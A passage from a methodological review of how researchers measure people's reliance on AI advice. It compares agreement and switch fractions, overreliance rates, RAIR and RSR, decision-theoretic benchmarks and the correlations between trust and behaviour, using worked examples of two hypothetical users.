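People can also explain their reasons. Before the maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues had people answer questions about Wikipedia texts with AI help. They expected a five-paragraph text to be harder than a one-paragraph text and to make the AI's explanations more useful. They stopped early because the effects were too small to be worth pursuing. At least 7 of 17 participants in one experiment and 17 of 57 in another wrote that they had skimmed, scanned or searched the longer text. These comments suggested that the longer text was hardly more work than the short one, which final answers alone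 would not have shown.

Open questions are better than rating scales for finding reasons. One student in the interviews had limited their AI use after a disputed accusation of cheating, not to learn more. This student could give the same rating as someone who avoided AI to practise writing, but the two might behave very differently under a new university policy.

Researchers can study some reliance only by asking users about it. People use chatbots on private phones, switch between products and discuss AI suggestions with friends, and no company or researcher has records of all of this. Researchers also cannot log use that has already happened. For personal advice, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest also asking about mood, stress and anxiety. The answers can show whether the advice helped, but researchers still need to ask separately whether people followed it.

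### Choosing and wording the questions

Using several items makes a score less sensitive to how a user happens to read one sentence. If k items measure the same thing and any two of them have a correlation of r, the reliability of their average (the share of variation in scores that is not random error) is approximately

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If the items in a scale correlate at 0.5 with each other, one item has a reliability of 0.5 and four items together have a reliability of 0.8. A long scale is not always necessary. *Beyond AI Literacy* describes a three-item version of a 12-item trust scale whose scores still changed when researchers varied how trustworthy the system was.

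However, averaging removes only errors that differ from item to item. A user who has forgotten that an idea came from the AI will answer all four items wrongly, but her answers will still be consistent. Hou's scale has an overall consistency of 0.84, which shows that its items are related, but not that people's answers are accurate.

To be averaged, the items also have to measure the same thing. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, people's willingness to act on the information alone, or after getting a colleague's opinion, did not differ between the chatbot and the dashboard, but people were more willing to rely on the chatbot after checking with another tool. The researchers analysed the three items separately. Averaging them would have hidden this difference or made it look like greater reliance on the chatbot in general.

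Asking after each case reduces the problems of memory and averaging. One question per case is usually enough, and four questions after each of 100 cases would exhaust people. To interrupt people less, the software can ask after a random tenth of cases without announcing which ones. Researchers can check whether the questions affect behaviour by asking a randomly chosen group only at the end and comparing that group's agreement fraction with that of the other participants. A questionnaire at the end is enough for learning about general strategies or reasons, if it comes soon after the task.

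The question should name a particular task and action, because "I rely on AI" could cover anything from spell-checking to medical advice. A better question is "In how many of the 100 cases you have just judged did you change your answer to the AI's?" The correct answer is 4 for A and 34 for B, so researchers can measure how far off each user's answer is. *Knowing About Knowing* uses the same method for performance, subtracting the number of questions people got right from the number they thought they had got right.

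A user's answer to such a question is easy to check against the log. It is mainly useful for judging how much to trust the user's answers to questions that cannot be checked this way, such as "In how many cases did you stop checking because the AI agreed with you?"

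## Judging whether the reliance was appropriate

Agreement, adoption and perceived reliance all measure how much someone relied on an AI system, but not whether they were right to do so. A doctor who changes her diagnosis to match the AI's has the same switch fraction whether the change helps or harms the patient. Campagner and colleagues compared four sets of diagnostic decisions by 330 clinicians in total. Clinicians and AI systems agreed in up to 81% of cases, but the AI's effect on decision quality varied widely.

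Researchers who know the true answers can separate correct advice from wrong advice and record how users responded to each. This shows how the reliance turned out, but not always whether it was sensible at the time.

### Overreliance and underreliance rates

The simplest measures use only the advice, the final answer and the true answer:

overreliance rate = cases where the user accepted wrong advice / cases where the advice was wrong

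underreliance rate = cases where the user rejected correct advice / cases where the advice was correct

The AI gave wrong advice in 20 of the 100 cases. User A's final answer matched the wrong advice in 11 of these (55%), and user B's in 14 (70%). The advice was correct in the other 80 cases, and A rejected it in 7 of them (9%) and B in 10 (12.5%).

B looks worse on both measures. But A had already made 10 of the 11 "overreliant" errors before seeing any advice, so the AI's advice led A to abandon a right answer only once, compared with nine times for B. The overreliance rate counts errors made before seeing the advice the same as errors caused by it.

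Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, call this the main weakness of the traditional rates. They add that the difference matters ethically, because an AI that persuades someone to abandon a right answer does them a harm that it does not do to someone who would have been wrong anyway.

### The eight possible outcomes

In a two-step protocol, the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) compares the three ways researchers label them. The last two columns add the counts for A and B.

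| First | Advice | Final | Traditional | Appropriateness of reliance | Technology dominance | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | appropriate reliance | excluded | beneficial reliance | 70 | 45 |
| right | right | wrong | underreliance | excluded | detrimental underreliance | 0 | 0 |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial overreliance | 3 | 25 |
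| wrong | right | wrong | underreliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance | 7 | 10 |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance | 9 | 6 |
| right | wrong | wrong | overreliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental overreliance | 1 | 9 |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | excluded | beneficial underreliance | 0 | 0 |
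| wrong | wrong | wrong | overreliance | excluded | detrimental reliance | 10 | 5 |

The traditional approach doesn't use the user's first answer. Schemmer and colleagues introduced the second approach, appropriateness of reliance, which covers only the four combinations where only the user or only the AI was right at first. They exclude the others because someone who starts with the same answer as the AI and keeps it may have relied on the AI or on themselves, and someone who abandons an answer they shared with the AI has relied on neither.

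*AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) takes the third approach, technology dominance, which studies how far an AI system's judgement overrides the user's, for better or worse. In this scheme, "overreliance" means giving up one's own answer for the AI's, so it can be beneficial. Readers therefore have to check which scheme a count of overreliance comes from. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten took the traditional approach, ten used appropriateness of reliance and two used technology dominance.

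Excluding the cases where both A and the AI were wrong removes the errors A would have made anyway, but it also removes any errors A would have noticed if the AI had not confirmed them.

The table also loses detail when a question has more than two options. A user who switches from one wrong answer to the AI's different wrong answer is counted in the bottom row, along with users who never switched. Researchers who use such questions should count these switches separately.

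### RAIR and RSR

Schemmer and colleagues summarise their four outcomes in two rates, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

RAIR = cases where the user changed to the right answer / cases where the user was first wrong and the AI right

RSR = cases where the user kept the right answer / cases where the user was first right and the AI wrong

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| First answers correct | 80% | 60% |
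| Final answers correct | 82% | 76% |
| Overreliance rate | 11/20 = 55% | 14/20 = 70% |
| Underreliance rate | 7/80 = 9% | 10/80 = 12.5% |
| RAIR | 3/10 = 30% | 25/35 = 71% |
| RSR | 9/10 = 90% | 6/15 = 40% |

By these rates, A rarely lets the AI correct a mistake, and B often gives up a right answer. Five of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a single figure instead, the share of initial disagreements that ended in a right answer. That share is nearly the same for A (12 out of 20, or 60%) and B (31 out of 50, or 62%), so it hides their opposite weaknesses.

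Neither rate means much without the other. Someone who switches in a random 30% of disagreements will have a RAIR of about 30% and an RSR of about 70%. The two rates add up to 100% on average for anyone who switches at random, however often they switch, so only a sum above 100% suggests that a user can tell good advice from bad. The sum is 120% for A and 111% for B, but with so few disagreements, either excess could easily be luck.

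The same check changes how to read Schemmer's own experiment. In it, 199 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's advice. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right on half of them. One group saw only the advice, and the other also saw which words had influenced the AI most.

| Group | RAIR | RSR | Sum | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI |
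|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 101.5% | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Advice with highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% | 108.3% | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Schemmer and colleagues take the RSR of 71.9% as a sign that people in the first group could recognise wrong advice. But these people also kept 70.4% of their wrong answers when the advice was correct, so they mostly stuck to their first answer whether it was right or not. The highlighted words seem to have helped a little, since RAIR rose (p = 0.05) while RSR hardly changed.

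Cabitza and colleagues use odds ratios where Schemmer and colleagues use percentages. Casolin and colleagues give the formula for automation bias, the tendency to accept an AI's wrong advice over one's own right answer, as

automation bias = d / (N − d) × (N − k) / k

where d is the number of right answers that the user dropped after wrong advice, k is the number that the user kept, and N is the number of all cases. A scores 0.10 (d = 1, k = 9) and B scores 1.55 (d = 9, k = 6). A value above 1 means that the user dropped more right answers than they kept, which is the same as an RSR below 50%. The ratio therefore adds little to RSR, and it has no value for a user who never keeps a right answer.

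Studies using these measures have not settled whether explanations help. Casolin and colleagues report that Cabitza's group found more automation bias when an AI explained its advice. In their own experiment with 274 people, Casolin and colleagues found no evidence that explanations improved any form of reliance. Explanations that showed examples seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret, but people who saw these explanations relied more on wrong advice.

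### When following wrong advice is reasonable

Suppose an AI is right in nine out of ten of its disagreements with a doctor, and nothing on the screen shows which one it got wrong. Her best policy is to follow it every time, but doing so would give her an RSR of 0%, the worst possible score.

Guo, Wu and colleagues argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that researchers should judge a user's strategy by what the user could have known, not by whether each piece of advice turned out to be right.

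They also point out that judging by outcomes can lead to contradictory conclusions, as it does for B. B's final accuracy of 76% is better than the 60% B reached alone but worse than the 80% B would have reached by always following the AI, which suggests that B followed the AI too little. But 14 of B's 24 final errors came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that B followed it too much.

To resolve this, Guo and colleagues compare the user with an imaginary rational user who sees the same information and chooses between the user's first answer and the AI's. Suppose the AI also showed B how confident it was. Its confidence was high in 30 of the 50 disagreements, and it was right in 27 of those. Its confidence was low in the other 20, and it was right in 8 of them.

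| Quantity | How to calculate it | Accuracy for B |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | always follow the AI or always keep the first answer, whichever is better | 80% |
| Rational benchmark | choose the better answer in each case, given the information shown | 84% |
| Mis-reliant benchmark | do the same, but switch as often as the user did | 83.2% |
| Actual performance | count the user's correct final answers | 76% |

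The rational user would switch in the 30 high-confidence disagreements, which gives 27 right answers, and keep B's first answer in the other 20, which gives 12. Adding the 45 cases where B and the AI were both right initially brings the total to 84. But B switched 34 times. A rational user who had to switch that often would also switch in four low-confidence cases, which would lower the total by 0.8 on average.

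B therefore lost 8 percentage points compared with the rational user. Switching too often accounts for only 0.8 points, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other 7.2 points are discrimination loss, which comes from switching in the wrong cases. To compare experiments, they divide both losses by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, which is 4 points here.

Even the rational user accepts the AI's advice in 8 of the 20 cases where it is wrong. These are the 5 cases where B made the same mistake and 3 where the AI was confident. So 40% is the lowest overreliance rate B could reasonably have achieved with this information.

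Guo and colleagues used the method to re-analyse a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Each question had four options, and the AI was about as accurate as the participants. People with AI advice did better than people alone or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not improve their performance further. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had caused overreliance, because they raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

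The re-analysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. The mis-reliant benchmark was close to the rational benchmark with every type of explanation, while people's actual performance was far below both. Nearly all the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Making people more sceptical of the AI in general would therefore have helped little, because they needed explanations that showed when it was likely to be wrong.

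The hardest part of the method is deciding what a rational user could have known. When every case is different, the data do not show how often the AI is right about any one kind of case. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues let the rational user learn from the experiment's own results, which can give that user hindsight. They acknowledge that this sets the benchmark too high. They repeated the analysis after grouping similar cases and report that their conclusions held.

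For some users, though, the choice matters a great deal. The AI was right in 10 of its 20 disagreements with A. A user with hindsight would have switched in exactly those 10 and reached 90%. By that standard, A seems to have lost 6 points by switching only 4 times and 2 more because one of those switches was wrong. But if nothing on the screen distinguished good advice from bad, switching more often would not have improved A's score on average.

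The framework also requires a first answer. It assumes that the user picks one of two answers, so it does not yet cover numerical estimates that fall between them.

### Accuracy can rise without better judgement

Many studies avoid these complications by reporting only how accurate people were with the AI's help. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show why this can mislead. Suppose a question has two options, the AI is right in a share p of cases, and users follow a share f of its advice without any ability to tell good advice from bad. They will be right when they follow correct advice or reject wrong advice, so

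expected accuracy = f × p + (1 − f) × (1 − p)

If an AI is right 70% of the time, people who follow half its advice will be right in 50% of cases, and people who follow 90% of it will be right in 66%. A new display could produce this improvement simply by making the AI look more impressive.

The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues fits this pattern. By the formula, the rise in agreement from the plainest display to the fullest would alone have raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points. Accuracy actually rose by 5.1 points.

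Equal gains in accuracy can also have opposite causes. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine two explanations that each raise accuracy from 50% to 60%, again with an AI that is right 70% of the time. With the first explanation, people are too cautious and follow only 30% of the advice, but all the advice they follow is correct. With the second, they follow 90%, and all the advice they reject is correct, so they choose what to reject as badly as possible.

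To separate the two, Schoeffer and colleagues calculate the best and worst accuracy possible for a given agreement fraction, then score each user from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) by where their accuracy falls in that range. A and B both rejected 16 pieces of advice from an AI that was right 80 times out of 100. Their accuracy would have been 96% if all 16 had been wrong and 64% if all 16 had been correct. A's actual accuracy of 82% gives a score of 0.56, and B's 76% gives 0.38. Someone who rejected advice at random would score about 0.20.

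The score needs no first answers, so researchers can use it with a one-step protocol. But it cannot separate skill at judging advice from skill at the task. A's first answers, given before any advice, already score 0.50. Schoeffer and colleagues also recommend the score for comparing experiments with different AI systems. This is risky because the score for random behaviour changes with the AI's accuracy. At A's and B's agreement fraction, random behaviour would score about 0.40 if the AI were right only 60% of the time.

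Both frameworks have helped researchers examine the two-step protocol. Guo and colleagues re-analysed an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested, and Schoeffer and colleagues re-analysed one in which people classified images. In both, people who answered before seeing the AI's advice came closer to the ideal amount of reliance but were slightly worse at choosing when to rely on the AI. Asking people to answer first may therefore make them more independent without making them better at judging advice.

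Schemmer and colleagues use a stricter test of accuracy, under which reliance is appropriate only if the person with AI help outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. A relied on the AI appropriately by this test, because A scored 82% with help, while A and the AI each scored 80% alone. B did not, although the advice raised B's accuracy by 16 percentage points and A's by only 2.

A's success may be luck. If A had switched in four disagreements chosen at random, A would still have reached at least 82% about 29% of the time. Schoeffer and colleagues warn of the same problem in small experiments. If an AI is right in 7 of 10 cases and a user follows 7 of its recommendations at random, the user has an 18% chance of outperforming the AI.

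### When there is no true answer

Without knowing the correct answers, researchers cannot calculate any of these rates. They can still measure how often users agreed with the AI or switched to its answer, but cannot tell whether a switch fraction of 68% is too high.

When the correct answers are unknown, researchers can use experts' judgement instead, as Mishra and colleagues did for car prices. An "overreliance" rate then measures how often users sided with the AI against the experts, so it is only as reliable as the experts' judgement. Researchers can also mix in cases with known answers, if these are similar enough to the rest that users treat them the same way.

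If a question has two options and earlier tests have shown how accurate the user and the AI are, researchers can estimate how often the AI is right when the two disagree. As a percentage of all cases,

disagreements where the AI is right = (all disagreements + AI's accuracy − user's accuracy) / 2

For B, this gives (50 + 80 − 60) / 2, or 35 of the 50 disagreements. For A, it gives (20 + 80 − 80) / 2, or 10 of 20. Both figures match the actual counts, so researchers could have worked out that B had better reason to switch than A, even without the true answers to these cases. The estimate assumes that the user and the AI are as accurate on the new cases as they were in the tests, and researchers cannot use it to tell whether a user switched in the right cases.

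For open-ended work, such as planning a career or drafting a policy, there may be no right answer. Researchers can then examine how people used the AI, for example whether they checked its claims more carefully when a mistake would have been serious. They can also measure benefits other than accuracy. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) argues that studies of AI in medicine focus too much on trust, reliance and performance on the task the AI was trained for, and so miss other ways it can be valuable to clinicians. A system that saves a doctor an hour of searching records may be worth using even if it never changes a diagnosis.

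## Why the measures disagree about the same user

The three measures rank users A and B in three different ways.

| Measure | A | B | Who relied more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 84% | 84% | neither |
| Switch fraction | 20% | 68% | B |
| Self-rating (1 to 7) | 6 | 3 | A |

Simple arithmetic explains the difference between the first two rows. The self-ratings are harder to explain, because several different causes could produce them.

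### How agreement depends on switching

A final answer can match the advice in two ways. Either the first answer already matched and the user kept it, or the first answer differed and the user switched. If users never leave an answer that matches the advice, then

agreement fraction = initial match rate + (1 − initial match rate) × switch fraction

Agreement is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84 for A and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.84 for B. Almost all of A's agreement is coincidental (the first term), while two fifths of B's comes from switching.

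Many other users would also reach 84%:

| Initial match rate | Switch fraction | Agreement fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 84% |
| 50% (user B) | 68% | 84% |
| 70% | 47% | 84% |
| 80% (user A) | 20% | 84% |
| 84% | 0% | 84% |

An agreement fraction of 84% is therefore compatible with any switch fraction from 0% to 84%. Researchers who know the initial match rate can work out the switch fraction by rearranging the equation:

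switch fraction = (agreement fraction − initial match rate) / (1 − initial match rate)

The equation also shows that agreement is a poor measure of changes in reliance when a user initially disagrees with the AI in few cases. A initially disagrees in only a fifth of cases, so doubling A's switch fraction from 20% to 40% would raise A's agreement by only 4 percentage points. The same 20-point rise in B's switch fraction would raise B's agreement by 10 points.

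Some users abandon answers that match the advice, perhaps because the AI's explanation reveals a flaw in their reasoning. The first term must then be multiplied by the share of matching answers that the user kept. If A had kept only 95% of them, A's agreement would have been 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.04, or 80%, the same as A's initial match rate. The advice would seem to have had no effect, even though A would have changed eight answers.

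### What a self-rating may be counting

The AI gave the same answer as A in 80 of the 100 cases, so A may feel that the AI was involved in nearly every decision and rate their reliance at 6. B faced 50 disagreements and rejected the advice in 16 of them. If B remembers those 16 cases best, B may choose a 3.

Both ratings could be accurate if A counted every match with the advice (84% of cases) and B counted only the changes (34%). On a scale from 1 to 7, A's 6 is 83% of the way up and B's 3 is 33%.

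If A stopped checking whenever the AI agreed, then A relied on it in many of the 80 matching cases, and the 20% switch fraction is the misleading figure. B's rating may be too low because of recall errors.

Researchers can test the first explanation by asking users separately whether the advice confirmed what they already thought. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) has a suitable item, "The advice was aligned with my initial opinion", which participants rated from 1 to 7.

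A would probably score high on it and B near the middle. If people with higher scores report more reliance even among those who switched equally often, they are probably counting confirmation as reliance.

Confirmation may affect trust in the same way. Raees and Papangelis point out that someone may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, without assessing its advice.

### Trust and behaviour in the same users

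Spillner and colleagues measured trust, agreement and switching in one experiment, which 298 of the 300 people they recruited online completed. Participants read data on the same 15 university students, including grades and tuition payments, and predicted whether each student would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI gave its own prediction for each student and was right in 11 of the 15 cases (73%).

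The researchers randomly assigned 152 of these participants to a one-step protocol and 146 to a two-step protocol. About half of each group saw an explanation, which highlighted the three facts that best supported the AI's prediction. After the last case, everyone rated the AI on a five-point trust questionnaire, with items on how reliable and competent it seemed. Participants learned how many of their answers were right only at the end.

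On average, participants agreed with the AI in 73% of cases, and those in the two-step groups switched to its answer in 35% of their disagreements. The equation implies that participants' initial answers matched the AI's in about 59% of cases. This is close to the 58% expected if their errors were independent of the AI's, given that participants were right 67% of the time before seeing the advice.

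| Pair of measures | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and agreement | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| Trust and switching | 0.25 | 0.09 to 0.39 |
| Agreement and switching | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.77 |

Agreement and switching, the two behavioural measures, shared about half of their variation (the squared correlation), while reported trust shared only about 6% with either one. Spillner and colleagues conclude that reported trust and reliance are related but distinct.

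The questionnaire measured trust, so these correlations do not show how well people can report their own reliance. Someone could accurately report every switch and still have a trust score that predicted few of them.

The correlation of 0.70 also does not show that two independent measures confirm each other, because switches are part of agreement. With averages and spreads like these, the equation would produce a correlation of roughly 0.77 even if people's willingness to switch were unrelated to how often they first matched the AI.

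Spillner and colleagues suggest that some people may have trusted the AI because it often confirmed their own view. Their correlations offer little support for this. If initial matches raised trust a lot, trust should correlate more strongly with agreement, which includes those matches, than with switching, which excludes them. Both correlations were 0.25, and by a rough calculation, trust and the initial match rate correlated at only about 0.05. That estimate is too uncertain to rule out a modest effect, and people like A could still count confirmation when they rate their reliance.

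The experiment also showed that trust and behaviour can respond to different things. People who felt they knew little about the subject trusted the AI less, but did not rely on it detectably less. Trust was higher with explanations than without them in the two-step protocol (3.34 against 3.20) but lower in the one-step protocol (3.09 against 3.25), and explanations had no stable effect on agreement.

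The two-step protocol, in contrast, increased overreliance, raising the odds of accepting wrong advice by a factor of about 1.6, but had no clear effect on average trust. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's view. But the AI made only four mistakes, the same four for everyone, so the effect may depend on those cases.

### Other correlations between trust and reliance

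Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust in AI-Generated Health Advice (TAIGHA) Scale and Short Version (TAIGHA-S)*, found a somewhat stronger link. They gave 385 people in the UK one medical scenario each and asked whether they would seek emergency care, see a doctor in the next few days or look after themselves. Participants then read AI advice, chose again and filled in the new trust scale. Among those who had first disagreed with the AI, the correlation between trust and switching to its advice was 0.37.

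The closer link may partly reflect what the scale measures. In the journal version of the paper, which has the same title, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) describe the scale as a measure of trust in one specific piece of advice. They had also defined trust as "willingness to follow health advice from an AI", which is close to reliance. Participants rated their trust after making their final choice, so some who had switched may have reported more trust because it justified the decision.

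The highest correlation comes from *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), where trust had a correlation of 0.425, across all participants, with how often they used an AI system's prediction. The 208 participants assessed eight claims, such as a report that a satanic-themed hotel was opening in Texas. For each claim, they saw the AI's verdict and how certain it was, and could open two pieces of evidence. They then chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research.

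However, the paper reports negative correlations between trust and agreement with the AI in all three groups: −0.35 for people who saw explanations of the AI's uncertainty, −0.17 for those who saw explanations of its verdict, and −0.35 for those who saw no explanation.

Three negative correlations within these groups cannot combine into a positive one of 0.425, because the groups' averages were too close together. Their average trust scores were 33.4, 33.9 and 32.0 on a scale from 10 to 50, and they used the AI's prediction in 52%, 58% and 54% of cases. Negative correlations within groups can produce a positive one overall if the groups differ greatly, for example if one group has both much higher trust and much higher use of the AI than another.

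At least one of the reported results must therefore be wrong. The three negative group figures average −0.29, which is also the correlation that Warren and colleagues report between trust and use of the evidence. The group figures may describe evidence use and have been placed in the wrong sentence, though only the raw data could confirm this. The overall figure of 0.425 is more credible because it fits the regression result reported beside it, but it is provisional until someone resolves the contradiction.

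In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which includes the same experiment, Sun (2026) repeats all four correlations but calls the trust scale "subjective reliance". That label could suggest that people reported how much they relied on the AI. However, the scale includes statements such as "I would characterise the AI system as honest", which a person could agree with even if they rejected every prediction.

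| Experiment | What people rated | What they did | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillner and colleagues | trust in the system | agreed with its advice | 0.25 |
| Spillner and colleagues | trust in the system | switched to its advice | 0.25 |
| Kopka and colleagues | trust in one piece of advice | switched to that advice | 0.37 |
| Warren and colleagues | trust in the system | used its prediction | 0.425 (provisional) |

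None of these experiments correlated perceived reliance with behaviour. The closest result is the weak correlation between the Offloading Score and developers' reports of how they divided the thinking with the AI.

### Distinct constructs or noisy measures?

One explanation for the low correlations is that trust and reliance are different. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a study of students' choices between AI and human experts, found in interviews and think-aloud sessions that students trusted AI less than experts but relied on it more. They used AI because it was available at all hours and they could make mistakes in private. A better trust questionnaire would not remove this gap, because convenience and privacy affect reliance without making the AI seem more trustworthy.

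*Beyond AI Literacy* also recommends distinguishing trust, reliance and dependency. It describes a separate dependency questionnaire, tested on 1,333 people, that covers preoccupation with AI. Someone can rely on AI for most of their work without being preoccupied with it.

The other explanation is that random error hides a stronger relationship. A standard formula, which the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904, describes the effect:

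observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

A measure's reliability is the share of its variation that is not random error. If two measures each have a reliability of 0.5, their observed correlation will be about 0.5 even if the things they measure are perfectly correlated.

Random error could be large in the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, because each person had only 15 cases. Agreement rates had a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points. If everyone had the same 73% chance of agreeing on every case, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of 11.4 points. If random error were that large, the reliability of the agreement fraction would be only 0.16.

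The true reliability is probably higher, because people were surely more likely to agree with the AI on some cases than on others, which reduces the role of luck. The next table shows how much the assumption matters. It also uses an assumed reliability of 0.9 for the trust questionnaire, slightly below the 0.94 that Kopka and colleagues report for theirs.

| Behavioural measure and assumption | Reliability | Highest correlation possible | Estimated true correlation |
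|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, all cases equally likely to produce it | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| Agreement, 95% likely on half the cases and 52% on the rest | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Switching, with six disagreements per person | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.39 |

Spillner and colleagues compare their correlation of 0.25 with the values above 0.70, or sometimes 0.50, that researchers usually expect from two measures of the same thing. Even if trust and reliance were identical, the correlation would have been well below 0.70 in two of the three rows, and below 0.50 in the first. The low correlation alone is therefore weak evidence that they are distinct.

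Noise is still unlikely to explain the whole gap. Switching gives the clearest evidence, because its estimated reliability is higher. Even if the observed correlation were 0.39, the top of its confidence interval, the corrected value would be only about 0.6. Trust and behaviour also responded differently to knowledge and to the protocol, which suggests that they are distinct. Trust and reliance are probably different but more closely related than a correlation of 0.25 indicates.

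Researchers can estimate reliability directly by splitting each user's cases into two random halves and correlating the results across users. They can raise it by collecting more cases. Increasing the reliability of the switch fraction from 0.45 to 0.8 would take just over 70 cases per person at the rate of disagreement in this experiment.

Collecting more cases will not correct errors in the questionnaire. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) found that the items of a trust questionnaire formed two factors, trust and distrust. A user may welcome an AI's help and still worry about its mistakes, and a single average of all the items would make that user look indifferent.

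### Comparing people and comparing cases

A rating of reliance given at the end of a session covers all the cases together. Correlating these ratings with behaviour across users therefore cannot show whether a user's self-reported reliance follows their own behaviour from case to case.

Suppose A and B had rated their reliance after every case, with these averages:

| User | Average rating when switching | Average rating otherwise | Overall average |
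|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 6 | 6.0 |
| B | 4 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

Both users report more reliance on the cases where they switched, so each user's ratings follow their behaviour. Yet B switched far more often than A and has a lower average rating. Comparing the two would suggest that people who rely more report less reliance, but A and B may use the scale differently.

The experiment by Kopka and colleagues avoids part of this problem because the rating and the decision concern the same piece of advice. But each person made only one such decision, and the data would need to include several rated cases per person to show whether people are more likely to follow the pieces of advice they trust more.

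Warren and colleagues came closer to measuring perceived reliance case by case by asking participants, after each claim, which information they had based their decision on. Participants used the AI's prediction in 55% of cases but named its verdict as a basis in only 41%. Many may have accepted the prediction because the evidence supported it, in which case both figures would be accurate.

But some of these reports are hard to interpret. In the group without explanations, the text labelled as an explanation only repeated the AI's verdict and confidence, but participants named this text as a basis for 34% of their decisions. They may have meant the verdict itself, so even a question asked immediately after a decision needs categories that users can tell apart.

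### Finding the cause

When measures disagree, the pattern suggests what to check first.

| Pattern observed | Likely cause | Check to run |
|---|---|---|
| Same agreement, different switch fractions | users first matched the AI at different rates | calculate each user's initial match rate and apply the equation |
| Agreement lower than the equation predicts | users left answers that matched the advice | count matching first answers that changed |
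| High self-rating, few switches | the user counts confirmation as reliance, or stopped checking after it | ask how often the advice matched the first answer, and compare checking on cases with and without advice |
| Low self-rating, many switches | the user forgot switches, was reluctant to report them, or counted them as a share of all cases | ask for the number of switches right after the task and compare it with the log |
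| High trust, little reliance, or the reverse | other influences, such as convenience, time pressure or confidence in one's own answer | ask for reasons, or vary one of these influences at random |
| Weak correlation between self-reports and behaviour | distinct constructs, noisy measures, or both | estimate the reliability of each measure and correct the correlation |
| Positive correlation overall, negative within groups | large differences between groups, or a reporting error | compare the group averages and recalculate from the raw data |
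| Ratings follow switches within users but not between them | users interpret the scale differently | collect ratings after several cases and analyse each user's changes separately |

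## What a measure taken after the decision can still change

Researchers can work out why two measures disagree only after the user has answered. The findings can still improve the next version of the system or the user's training, but whether they can also prevent a mistake depends on when the data arrive.

### The timing argument

Agreement and switching can be measured only after the user gives a final answer, and perceived reliance only after the user then reports it. All three measures therefore come too late to guide help with the decision they describe. They can guide only training, system redesign or help with later decisions.

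Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about chatbots in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. They object to judging overreliance from finished work alone, and want software to detect it while the user is still working. They also argue that a finished answer cannot show whether the user weighed the AI's advice or accepted it blindly.

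| Measure | Last input needed | Who supplies it | Earliest use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | final answer | the user | next case |
| Switch fraction and weight of advice | final answer | the user | next case |
| Perceived reliance | rating | the user | next case if the user rates every case, otherwise next session |
| Overreliance, underreliance, RAIR and RSR | true answer | experts, an answer key or later events | first case after the true answer arrives |
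| Offloading Score | end of the recording | recording software | next task |

The last column shows when a single result could first be useful, but a reliable rate takes longer to estimate. If B had switched in seven of the first ten disagreements, the 95% interval for B's switch fraction would still run from 40% to 89%. To reach ten disagreements, B would need about 20 cases and A would need about 50.

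### When a late measure is early enough

The argument holds for a single irreversible decision, but people often use an AI system for hours, and a measure that comes too late for one case may still help with the next. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that a person's overreliance rate was stable throughout the experiment, so early cases give some indication of how much that person will overrely in later ones. Personality questionnaires were much less useful, because their correlations with overreliance were only marginal.

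A rating given after one decision may also help with the next. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tests whether the trust a user reports after one problem predicts whether they will switch to the AI's answer on the next. If it does, software could add a warning to the next piece of advice after a very high rating. The correlations of 0.25 to 0.37 between trust and switching in other experiments suggest that a rating would predict switching only weakly, though those experiments compared different people, not successive cases. Raees and Papangelis note that most experiments apply fixed measures to each interaction and rarely study how a user's reliance develops.

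In a long conversation with a chatbot, it may not be clear when the user decides. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore propose tracking the AI's influence turn by turn and the user's adoption over the session. Someone who pastes the chatbot's paragraph into a report has adopted it, but can still delete it before sending the report.

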